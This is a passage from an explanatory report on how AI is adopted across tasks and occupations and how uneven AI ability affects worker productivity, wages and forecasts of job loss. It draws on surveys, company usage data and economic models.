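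Actual use varies far more across countries than exposure does. In Murugan and colleagues' fitted relationship, an increase of 0.10 in national exposure goes with 12 times as much use of Claude per working-age person. Across the whole range, from Burundi to Luxembourg, exposure differs by a factor of 2.6, and the fit would predict that use differs by a factor of more than 250. Income, internet access and language presumably account for much of the difference in use, so the fit doesn't show how much of it is due to exposure.

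### What workers report using AI for

The best measure of adoption by task comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that is weighted to match official statistics on the workforce. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses four rounds of the survey from August 2025 to May 2026, covering nearly 14,000 workers in all.

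Nobody could answer questions about thousands of tasks, so the researchers first asked for each person's occupation and showed them the ten most important activities that O*NET lists for that occupation. People ticked the ones they did, 4.7 on average, and then the ones that generative AI regularly helped them with. The researchers used the answers to calculate two adoption rates, the share of workers in an occupation who use AI at all and the share of people doing a task who use AI for it.

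| | Highest adoption | Lowest adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Computer and information research scientists, 87.3% | Animal caretakers, 5.3% |
| Tasks | Reading documents to gather technical information, 61.3% | Driving vehicles, collecting specimens from patients and several others, 0% |

Bick and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. At least a fifth also use it for more than 40% of tasks, but more than half use it for only 2.8% of tasks, and no task has more than 70% of workers using it. Even in occupations where almost everyone uses AI, workers use it for different parts of the job. The survey probably misses some use, since people may not notice AI built into other software. It also counts any regular help, so a worker who asks AI for an outline counts the same as one who has it write the whole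 report.

Whether someone uses AI for a task depends more on the worker than on the task. Differences between tasks explain about 11% of the variation in AI use, and adding each worker's general tendency to use AI raises this to 44%. Age, sex, race and education explain little of that tendency. Two people with the same job often differ more in their use of AI than two jobs do on average, and no exposure score can capture differences between people in the same job.

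### Where exposure and adoption part ways

Bick and colleagues compared their adoption rates with several exposure scores. The table gives the share of the variation in adoption that each score explains.

| Exposure score | Between occupations | Between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| α (direct exposure only) | 5% | 7% |
| β | 40% | 34% |
| ζ (all exposure) | 50% | 44% |
| Felten and colleagues, 2021 | 53% | Not available |

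α has almost no predictive value. One reason may be that developers have since built much of the software that the 2023 raters imagined, such as tools that let a chatbot search the web or read a company's files. The score that did best, by Felten and colleagues, matches the abilities an occupation needs to those AI had shown, and it appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT. A score that old can't reflect the particular strengths of language models, so it probably predicts well because it identifies jobs that consist of handling information.

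Some researchers combine predicted exposure and recorded use into one score. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that such a score isn't independent evidence of adoption, because it includes the prediction.

The largest misses show what exposure leaves out. The predictions in the next table come from ζ.

| Occupation | Actual adoption | Predicted adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
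| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 49.0% | 20.6% |
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7% | 19.5% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |

Bick and colleagues think that clerical workers face more obstacles, such as confidential records, fixed procedures and less experience with technology, while workers with more freedom over how they do their jobs find uses that raters didn't foresee. The pattern is plausible for special education teachers, who can use AI to plan lessons, but the figure for construction equipment operators is harder to believe. Some occupations in the survey have as few as 20 responses, which gives a rate of 50% a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The most extreme gaps in a long list of occupations are also the most likely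 to be partly due to chance.

### What chat logs count

AI companies measure use from the other end, by classifying their users' conversations. Anthropic does this for Claude in its Economic Index, OpenAI for ChatGPT, and Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) for Microsoft's Copilot. These samples are huge, and they don't depend on anyone's memory. But a company can see only its own users, and it counts conversations instead of people. Bick and colleagues show that a task's share of the conversations is proportional to three things multiplied together:

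share of chats ∝ share of work × adoption rate × chats per use

Suppose task A makes up 2% of all work, 60% of the people who do it use AI, and they need ten chats each time. Task B makes up 20% of all work, 30% of the people who do it use AI, and they need two chats each time. Multiplying the three numbers gives the same result for both tasks, so they would have the same share of the chats, although adoption is twice as high for A and B makes up ten times as much work.

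Classification causes a further problem. O*NET tasks usually combine an activity with its purpose. If an economics professor asks AI to analyse data for a paper, O*NET would file this under researching topics in the professor's field. A classifier that sees only the chat is likely to file it under analysing data, which isn't on O*NET's list for economics professors. Bick and colleagues argue that chat logs therefore assign too many conversations to a few generic activities. The survey and company figures for the largest tasks are:

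| Task | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers whose occupation lists it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing written materials | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Designing computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gathering information from various sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Directing an organisation's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

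The ten largest tasks make up 22% of AI use in the survey, but 46% in the Claude data, 53% in the ChatGPT data and 61% in the Copilot data. Use is concentrated in the Copilot data even though Tomlinson and colleagues' method can count a conversation towards several tasks and separates what the user wanted from what the AI did.

The objection is strong where researchers use chat logs to infer which occupations use AI most, but weaker as a criticism of the logs themselves. If a manager has AI tidy up a memo, the survey may record help with directing operations, which describes the manager's job but not what the AI did. The label "editing" is more useful for measuring where AI is strong. The sources are more consistent on the order of tasks than on their exact shares. The rank correlations between the three companies' data are 0.62 to 0.69, and those between the survey and the companies' data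 are 0.35 to 0.57.

Anthropic's June report partly provides the classification by activity that Bick and colleagues recommend. It sorts conversations by what they produced into more than 30 categories, which don't depend on knowing the user's occupation. The most common products were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

Chat logs also make exposure scores look more accurate than the survey does. According to Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), 68% of Claude use fell on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated feasible for a language model alone ("directly exposed"), and 3% on tasks they rated infeasible. In the survey, direct exposure hardly predicts which occupations use AI. Classifiers that favour generic writing and coding tasks will tend to pick directly exposed tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

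The survey asks workers about their own use of AI, so it can miss work that AI does without them. If a firm installs an AI system that answers customers' billing questions, its remaining staff may never use it. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic found that customer service was common among requests sent through its programming interface, which businesses use to build automated systems. The survey's 30.1% for customer service representatives may therefore understate how much of their work AI does, and the same could be true of data entry.

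### New kinds of task, or more of the same?

If AI were becoming able to do new kinds of work, people should eventually use it for them. In November 2025, Anthropic found that people used Claude for more than 3,000 distinct work tasks, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations on the Claude website. By February 2026, the top ten made up 19%, but almost all the tasks had appeared in earlier samples. The share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks had hardly changed, at about 49%.

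Use of the website became less concentrated mostly because of changes in who was using it and why. Coding moved to other Anthropic products, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of school holidays. On the programming interface, the top ten tasks grew from 28% of traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February, so business use became more concentrated.

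Anthropic released a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, between the November and February samples, yet almost no new types of task appeared. This suggests that ability wasn't the main limit on which tasks people used Claude for, at least over three months. But O*NET's task categories are broad. Someone who used to ask for help with one formula and now hands over a whole financial model may still be doing the same task, so a large increase in difficulty could be missing from the logs.

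The US survey also suggests that newer users have taken up AI for much the same tasks as earlier users did. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a Washington Center for Equitable Growth column on the same research, reports that the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, while the hours that users spent on it each week stayed flat. Tasks with high adoption in one round of the survey mostly had high adoption in the others, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.76.

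Firms that use AI also tend to use it for only a few purposes. According to TechInformed, a Census Bureau working paper found that 57% of firms using AI in at least one business function used it in only one to three functions, and that nearly 65% of firms using generative AI for workers' tasks limited it to one to three types of task.

AI use may keep spreading even if AI doesn't improve. Bick and colleagues found that workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. They also tested whether using AI for one task leads workers to use it for others. People who use AI a lot may simply like it, so the researchers predicted each worker's use from how often other workers used AI for the same tasks. When AI use on a worker's other tasks was ten percentage points higher, use on the task in question was 5.4 to 7 points higher. This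 supports the idea that workers apply what they learn from using AI on one task to others, provided that enthusiasts within an occupation don't also choose the tasks that suit AI best.

Anthropic similarly found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about four percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users, after accounting for differences in task, model and country. Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who had poor results may have stopped using it. But if practice does improve results, AI's success rate on a task will rise as its users gain experience, and researchers studying chat logs could mistake this for progress in the model.

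### Uneven use with even ability

Bick and colleagues also offer a simple model of why adoption can differ between tasks that AI does equally well. A worker uses AI for a task if its productivity gain g is greater than the cost of adopting it:

g > μ + ξ + ε

Here μ is a barrier that affects everyone who does the task, such as a privacy rule. ξ is the worker's own cost, which is lower for people with experience of AI, and ε covers everything else. Suppose AI gives the same productivity gain on writing adverts and on updating medical records. Set ε to zero, let ξ be spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 among workers, and let μ be 0.1 for adverts and 0.5 for medical records. The shares of workers using AI would be:

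| Productivity gain on both tasks | Adverts | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 50% |

AI is equally good at both tasks in every row, so it improves evenly, but adoption is very uneven. Use of AI for medical records starts only after the gain passes 0.5, so someone who looked only at adoption might conclude that AI had suddenly learned the task.

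Regulation and liability are the most likely barriers to adoption in the survey. The tasks with much lower adoption than predicted include prescribing treatments, ordering medical tests, and checking documents for compliance. Errors in these tasks have serious consequences, and the data are often confidential. Eloundou's raters never tested whether AI could do these tasks well, so the low adoption does not prove that it can.

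Cost can have the same effect, because some workers' time is worth more than others'. Suppose AI saves a worker an hour, but checking the result takes 20 minutes and the AI costs $20. The worker gains 40 minutes. At the $24 an hour that statistical assistants earn in Anthropic's June report, that time is worth $16, so using AI loses money. At a pharmacist's $68 an hour, it is worth about $45, so using AI saves money. The cost of the AI also depends on what it produces. A typical conversation that builds an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and one that produces an explanation uses about a fifth of the median.

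Price also influences which model people use. In February, users of the Claude website chose Opus, then Anthropic's most expensive class of model, for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks. People therefore use weaker models for more of the lower-paid work, so success rates in the logs could differ between occupations even if the best model were equally good at everything.

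Integration takes longer to measure because a firm can give its staff a chatbot in a day, but changing who approves what may take years. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Some tasks also depend on data that the AI can't reach. Only 10.7% of people who estimate project costs use AI for it, compared with a predicted 27.8%, and Bick and colleagues suggest that AI may need access to the organisation's data to be useful there.

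People's limited attention restricts the use of AI even at a company with cheap access and willing staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff have started building tools to monitor the agents. Limited attention will restrict AI use less on tasks whose results a person can check quickly than on tasks that produce long reports, whatever the quality of the AI's work.

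These barriers can also fall suddenly. Bick and colleagues point to systems that comply with US medical privacy law as one way to increase use. In the example above, a system that cut the barrier for medical records from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the share of workers using AI from 0% to 50%, even if the model did not improve. Medical secretaries may be in roughly this position, with 16.8% adoption against a predicted 61%.

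## How uneven ability makes workers and AI complements

A medical secretary who starts using AI for records still has to calm worried patients and chase doctors for signatures. The more the clinic depends on these other tasks, the more the time saved on records is worth. David Autor argued in 2015, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), that automation generally raises the value of the tasks it can't take over. An AI that is good at some of a job's tasks and bad at others leaves such tasks to the worker, so improving it can make the worker more valuable. How much the worker's value rises, and for how long, depends on how the tasks fit together.

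### How tasks combine into output

Economists usually describe the combination of tasks with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For two equally important tasks, it is:

Y = [½ × x₁^ρ + ½ × x₂^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each task done, and ρ is a number no greater than 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses this function for a worker who can choose whether to let a machine do one of the tasks. The worker accepts only if the machine does more of that task than the worker would, so x₁ is the larger of the two amounts.

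Suppose the worker does 1 unit of each task, which gives an output of 1. The table shows output with a machine that does 4 units of the first task, and with one that does 100.

| Elasticity σ | ρ | Machine does 4 units | Machine does 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.5 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.6 | 1.98 |
| 0.2 | −4 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 |

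In the bottom row the formula becomes Y = min(x₁, x₂), so the weakest task sets output. A firm that can draft 100 contracts a day but negotiate only one will sign only one a day. Whenever σ is below 1, output has a limit, however much the machine improves. With σ at 0.5, the limit is twice the original output. The 2003 model of routine and nonroutine work has an elasticity of 1, so it has no such limit.

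The table assumes that the worker spends the same time on the second task as before. Usually a worker who no longer does one task can spend more time on the others. If a job needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and AI takes over a share s of the working time, each unit of output takes only 1 − s as long. Output per hour therefore rises by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Automating half of the time a job takes doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The gains grow as more of the job is automated. Going from 50% to 60% raises output from 2 to 2.5 times its original level, while going from 80% to 90% raises it from 5 to 10 times.

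### Ten equal tasks and two kinds of AI

Imagine a job with ten essential tasks that each take an hour. An "even" AI succeeds at each task 70% of the time. A "jagged" AI always succeeds at seven of the tasks and always fails at the other three. Both have an average success rate of 70%.

The even AI gets all ten tasks right only 2.8% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power), so the worker checks each result, which takes a fifth of an hour, and redoes the 30% that are wrong. The job then takes 10 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 5 hours instead of 10, so output doubles. The jagged AI never finishes the job, so the firm still needs the worker, but the worker has only three tasks left and output rises to about 3.3 times its original level.

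Now let both improve. The even AI succeeds 99% of the time on each task, and the jagged AI masters two more tasks.

| AI | Average success | Jobs finished unaided | Worker's hours per job | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 70% on each task | 70% | 2.8% | 5 | 2× |
| Jagged, seven tasks of ten | 70% | 0% | 3 | 3.3× |
| Even, 99% on each task | 99% | 90% | 2.1 | 4.8× |
| Jagged, nine tasks of ten | 90% | 0% | 1 | 10× |

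The even AI finishes 90% of jobs alone, so a firm that can tolerate a fault in one job out of ten doesn't need the worker. The jagged AI is worse on average, but it multiplies the worker's output by ten and can't finish a job without the worker. An average success rate doesn't show how much a worker produces with AI or how easily the firm could do without the worker, which are separate questions.

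The 2.8% assumes that the AI's errors on different tasks are unrelated. If all its errors fell in the same jobs, for instance because some clients were unusual, it would finish 70% of jobs alone. The even AI would then threaten the worker much earlier.

The jagged AI's advantage also depends on the worker knowing which seven tasks it does well. If the worker had to check all ten, the job would take 2 hours of checking and 3 hours of work, and output would only double, as it does with the even AI. If the worker trusted the AI on everything, every job would have three tasks done wrong.

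### What happened when consultants could not see the boundary

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested what people do when they can't tell where the jagged frontier lies. They had 758 management consultants do realistic tasks, giving some of them GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and others no AI. On 18 tasks inside the frontier, consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand gained the most.

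For the task outside the frontier, the consultants had to advise a company using spreadsheet figures and interview notes. Those with AI reached the correct answer 19 percentage points less often than those without it. The AI's answers looked as convincing on this task as on the others.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old, and what it could and couldn't do is a poor guide to current models. The harm also comes from a single task, which the researchers chose because they expected AI to fail at it, so the 19 points don't measure how much damage misplaced trust does in ordinary work. Misplaced trust could still do damage wherever workers can't tell good output from bad, and newer models may make the problem worse if their remaining errors are harder to spot.

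Murugan and colleagues cite a study in which generative AI raised the number of issues resolved per hour in a large call centre by 15%, with larger gains for less experienced staff. By the speed-up formula, automating 13% of working time would produce the same gain.

Both studies found that AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers, but *Automation Experiments and Inequality* shows that the effect can reverse as machines improve. Suppose σ is 0.5, and one worker does 2 units of each task while another does 0.5, so the first produces four times as much. A machine that does 2 units of one task helps only the weaker worker and shrinks the gap to 2.5 times. A machine that does 100 units helps both but widens the gap back to 3.9 times, because output then depends almost entirely on the other task, where the stronger worker still produces four times as much.

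### Quality that multiplies

In many jobs, doing one task badly spoils the rest. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows only most of a recipe and a drummer who is only mostly on the beat. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer modeled such work by multiplying together the quality of each task to get the quality of the product. He named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

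Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When machines take over some tasks at a given quality, the worker spreads the time saved over the remaining tasks and so does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

In a simple example, a worker has ten hours for ten tasks, and the quality of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, so four times the hours doubles the quality. A machine does any task at a quality of 1, which the worker achieves in one hour.

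| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | None | 1 |

Automating six tasks raises output more than sixfold, even though the machine is no better than the worker was at the start. Automating eight is worse than automating six because the worker would have done the extra two tasks better than the machine.

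The example also reproduces two of Gans and Goldfarb's results. They find that automating one task changes the return to automating others, so a firm can't decide task by task, and that firms may have to automate several tasks at once or none. If each machine costs 0.7 units of output, a single machine loses money because it adds only 0.6, but four machines cost 2.8 and add 3.6. A firm could therefore ignore AI for years and then automate four tasks together without any sudden improvement in the AI.

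Wages can rise in this setting, because the worker's output on the remaining tasks multiplies everything the machines do. With six tasks automated, removing the worker would cut output from 6.3 to 1. A worker with fewer tasks is also harder for machines to displace. If the worker spends all ten hours on the last task, its quality is 3.2, so a machine's quality would have to more than triple for it to take over.

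EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that the wage effect is harder to predict once full automation is credible. A worker may contribute more than ever while the firm's alternative to employing them also improves, which weakens their position in pay negotiations.

The focus mechanism matters only if extra time improves the work. A doctor with more time for a diagnosis may well make a better one, but spending longer on signing a form doesn't improve the result. When extra time barely improves quality, automation frees hours without making the remaining tasks more valuable. The firm would then benefit only if it had more jobs to give the worker.

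### Chains of steps with one check at the end

The ten-task example ignored the order of the tasks. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue that the order matters because a person can let AI do several steps in a row and check only the final result. A data scientist might have AI fetch the data, analyse them and draft the report, and then read only the report.

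In their model, every step is essential. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI attempt it and check the result, repeating the attempt until it succeeds. If AI does a run of steps, which the paper calls a chain, it must get all of them right. The expected human time for a chain is:

time = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here t is the time to instruct the AI and check the last step, and each q is the AI's chance of success on one step. One of the paper's examples has three steps:

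| Step | Time by hand | Human time per AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm considers each step separately, it should have a person do steps 1 and 2 and use AI only for step 3, for a total of 35.4. If AI does all three steps, each attempt succeeds only 26% of the time, but checking an attempt adds just 4 to the total, so the expected total is 15.6. AI does step 2, even though it usually fails at it, because having a person do that step would also require checking or redoing step 1. Workers are therefore not always safe in a task that AI does badly, especially if AI does the neighbouring tasks well.

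Two jobs with equal exposure to AI can therefore gain different amounts. In the ten-task example, suppose the seven tasks the jagged AI does well come one after another, and a single check covers them all. The worker then needs 3.2 hours per job, and output rises by a factor of 3.1. If the three hard tasks split those seven into four runs, the worker needs four checks and 3.8 hours, and output rises by a factor of only 2.6. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing, where AI can do a block of preparation in one go, with tutoring, where the same kind of work alternates with questions from the student.

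Steady improvement in AI can also lead to sudden reorganisation. In another of the paper's examples, with one easy and one hard step, the firm uses no AI until AI's success rate on the easy step reaches 50%. It then uses AI for that step alone until the rate reaches about 92%, when AI takes over both steps, even though it succeeds at the hard one only about 40% of the time.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know the order in which people do a job's tasks, which O*NET doesn't record. They had GPT-5-mini order each occupation's tasks, and also used a catalogue of 525 groups of business processes whose order practitioners had documented. In both sources, the steps people use AI for tend to be adjacent. Among similar steps, those surrounded by steps done with AI are more likely to be done with AI themselves. Among jobs with the same share of exposed steps, people use AI for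 fewer steps when the exposed ones are more scattered.

These results support the idea that order matters, but they depend on chat records from Claude, which don't show whether anyone checked the intermediate steps. They also don't establish the size of the savings. The model assumes that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. For the even AI at 70%, the best arrangement of chains would then make output five times as high, compared with the doubling calculated above. But METR's software agents mostly either succeed every time at a given task or fail every time, so retries may be worth much less than in the model.

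A further assumption is that a longer chain takes no more time to check. A mistake in the data that AI fetched may not show in a polished report, and a worker has to go back through the steps to find it. Demirer and colleagues note that chains would still be worthwhile if each added step needed a little extra checking, as long as that checking took less time than doing the step separately.

### What sets the worker's pay

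Higher output per hour doesn't guarantee higher pay. Demirer and colleagues assume that, once firms have had time to redesign jobs, hourly pay is proportional to the total skill a job requires. A professor earns a professor's wage even while wiping the board, because handing that chore to someone else would take more time than it saves. When AI takes over a step inside a chain, the job no longer requires the skill for that step.

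In the ten-task example, suppose each task requires one unit of skill. If the jagged AI takes over seven tasks and checking needs no skill, the job requires three units, so hourly pay falls by 70% even though output per hour has risen 3.3 times. The firm's wage bill per job falls from 100 (10 units of pay for 10 hours) to 9 (3 units for 3 hours). This result conflicts with the higher wages that are possible in the O-ring model because the two differ on how scarce the remaining skill is. If anyone could learn the three remaining tasks, competition between workers would keep pay close to the cost of learning them, but if few people could, those workers could demand a share of the extra output.

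AI may also change job boundaries. When AI reduces the skill a task requires, it makes that task easier to combine with others in one job, but it also makes work easier to pass between people, so Demirer and colleagues can't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* gives conditions for each outcome. Automation tends to split a job if the machine has a standard interface that anyone can use, and to widen the job if the machine's operator needs to know the context. In that model, the wage depends on the job's most expert task, so automating the easier tasks would not by itself cut pay.

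Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, develop this last idea and test it on four decades of data. They rank tasks by the expertise required and assume that a worker who can do a task can also do every easier one. Each worker must be able to do all the tasks in the occupation that machines don't do. In the model, machines never take over tasks that require no special expertise, such as greeting customers.

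Suppose that machines start with the least expert tasks and work upwards. As they take over an occupation's supporting tasks, its pay rises, because workers get more done and the job still requires scarce expertise. Once machines take over the last expert task, anyone can do the job, and its pay drops abruptly to that of other jobs that anyone can do. An occupation's pay can therefore rise until shortly before it collapses, while pay keeps rising in occupations that still require expertise.

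Autor and Thompson illustrate the effect with two kinds of clerk. Computers took over routine work from both, but accounting clerks still had to solve problems that require training, while inventory clerks were left largely with counting, stocking and weighing. These are their US figures, with pay adjusted for inflation:

| Occupation | Hourly pay, 1980 → 2018 | Employment, 1980 → 2018 |
|---|---|---|
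| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | $13.07 → $18.17 | 1.62 million → 1.11 million |
| Stock and inventory clerks | $14.30 → $12.43 | 0.54 million → 1.48 million |

Across 303 occupations, removing inexpert tasks was associated with higher pay and lower employment relative to other occupations, and removing expert tasks with the reverse. Employment moves the opposite way from pay because a job that requires less expertise is open to more people. For the accounting clerks, Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation, that more productive clerks satisfied the demand for bookkeeping.

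The researchers measured expertise by the words in each task's official description, assuming that specialists use words that are rare elsewhere, so "conduit" suggests an expert task but "colour" does not. The method makes some mistakes, because "mop" is fairly rare in print and physicists' tasks often have plain descriptions. The researchers partly corrected for this with a list of 3,000 words familiar to fourth-graders, and the resulting scores predict which occupations pay more.

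The order in which machines take over tasks is less certain for AI than for earlier computers. In Autor and Thompson's main case, automation moves from easy tasks to expert ones, though their framework allows any order. AI can be excellent at advanced mathematics and poor at judging whether a car will fit into a parking space. If AI takes over the expert tasks first, a worker could become 3.3 times as productive and still earn less, because almost anyone can do the three remaining tasks. A translator whose AI translates well but leaves the formatting would probably lose, while a tax adviser whose AI fills in the forms but can't judge a disputed deduction would probably gain.

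Exposure scores can't distinguish the adviser from the translator, because they ignore how much expertise the remaining tasks require.

### When the last bottleneck falls

One objection is that complementarity is temporary. In the ten-task example, the worker becomes ten times as productive once AI can do nine of the tasks but unnecessary once it can do all ten, so the worker's value would peak just before it disappeared.

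The objection may even be too mild, because pay can fall before AI can do every task. The 2024 economics paper *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* models an economy in which machines take over a growing share of tasks. In the model, total wages rise at first, then peak and fall while there are still tasks that machines can't do. They fall because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, until an hour of human work is worth no more than an hour of machine work.

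One of the paper's examples has ten times as much machine capacity as labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, so tasks are strong complements. For a fixed amount of both, the usual formula is:

output = [Φ⁵ / K⁴ + (1 − Φ)⁵ / L⁴]^(−1/4)

wage = [(1 − Φ) × output / L]⁵

Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is machine capacity (10) and L is labour (1). The results are:

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
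|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

The wage peaks at almost seven times its original level when machines can do about 82% of tasks, so workers who saw only the first 80% of this process would have good reason to think that automation was making them rich. By 91%, the wage has fallen back to its original level, though output is eleven times as high.

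The fall is this steep because machine capacity is fixed and workers can switch freely to any remaining task. In reality, an unemployed translator can't quickly become an electrician, so workers would take longer to crowd into the remaining tasks, and the people already doing the scarce ones would keep their higher pay for a while. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Pascual Restrepo says that if AI spreads only as fast as firms can get hardware, wages change gradually and workers have time to move. If algorithms improve in leaps, workers whose tasks AI can't yet do earn large but temporary premiums, while others see their pay drop suddenly. Fortune compares these premiums to the high pay of electricians and plumbers on data-centre sites, though a building boom would raise their pay even if AI had automated nothing.

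Automating nearly everything doesn't necessarily eliminate labour income. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) works out when labour income survives as the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero. It survives if better tools or more capital raise the value of human work on those tasks fast enough to make up for their shrinking share. For example, if the share halves every year, the value of work on the remaining tasks has to double every year to keep total labour income constant. Few technologies have sustained growth like that for long, so for labour income to survive many years, the share would have to shrink slowly.

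The other reply to the objection is that the last bottleneck can take a very long time to remove. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by US regulators, yet radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent, explain results and sign reports. An ageing population has increased the demand for scans, so the shortage doesn't prove that AI made radiologists more valuable. Still, the case shows that AI can become very good at a job's best-known task without ending the job within a decade.

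The timing of AI's progress on a worker's last tasks also matters. In the ten-task example, a worker with three tasks left produces 3.3 times as much as at the start. If AI masters those tasks several years apart, the worker's output rises to five times and then ten times its starting level before the job disappears, which allows time to save, retrain or move. If AI improves at the same pace on all three and masters them in the same year, the job disappears without output rising above 3.3 times its starting level.

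## What each pattern implies for forecasts of job loss

In the ten-task example, the worker loses the job when AI masters the last task. A forecaster can't predict how many jobs an occupation will lose from that date alone, because firms may not trust AI with the work, may take years to install it, or may sell so much more of their product that they need as many people as before. The pattern of AI's progress affects several of these factors, as well as how much warning workers get and whether they have other tasks to move to.

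### From task success to jobs

Lee (2026), in *Position*, divides forecasting into what AI can do, how far people adopt it, how they reorganise work around it, and what happens across the labour market. Forecasters also need to know how reliable AI must be before firms trust it, and how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper. The table applies the resulting five steps to an invented occupation of 100,000 translators.

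| Step | Invented figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | AI usually succeeds at tasks that fill 60% of translators' time | 60% of time at stake |
| Reliability | Firms trust it with half of that work | 30% |
| Adoption | Firms that do half of all translation install it | 15% |
| Reorganisation | Firms turn two-thirds of the time saved into fewer hours per translation | 10% |
| Demand | Translations get 10% cheaper and customers order 5% more | Employment falls by 5% |

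A forecaster who stopped after the first step might predict that 60,000 translators will lose their jobs, while the full calculation gives about 5,000. But errors in the middle steps multiply. If the shares for reliability, adoption and reorganisation were each 50% larger, firms would need 34% less time per translation, and about 19,000 translators would lose their jobs.

Forecasters often leave out the reorganisation of work. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, quoted in Chicago Booth Review, argue in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026) that most jobs consist of tasks that the same person must do together. If a translator has to read the whole document anyway to answer the client's questions, AI's draft saves less time than a list of the job's tasks implies.

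Adoption depends on the size of the firm as well as on what the AI can do. Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, said in an interview with Lorica (2026), *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, that the fixed costs of putting AI to work favour large firms. If a system costs $1 million to set up and saves a fifth of the time of staff who earn $60,000 a year, a firm with 500 such staff recovers the cost in two months, while a firm with ten needs more than eight years. Even if AI improved at the same pace on every task, workers in large firms would feel the effects first.

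### When output per worker doubles

Higher output per worker can raise or lower employment. It depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. In symbols:

employment = P^(−ε) / g

Suppose output per worker doubles and the price halves. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, sales rise by 41%, but each sale takes half as much labor, so employment falls by 29%. If the elasticity is 1.5, sales rise to 2.8 times their old level and employment rises by 41%.

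Halving the labour in each unit halves the price only if the firm has no other costs. If wages make up 60% of costs and nothing else gets cheaper, the price falls by 30%.

| Elasticity | Employment if the price halves | Employment if the price falls by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 71% |
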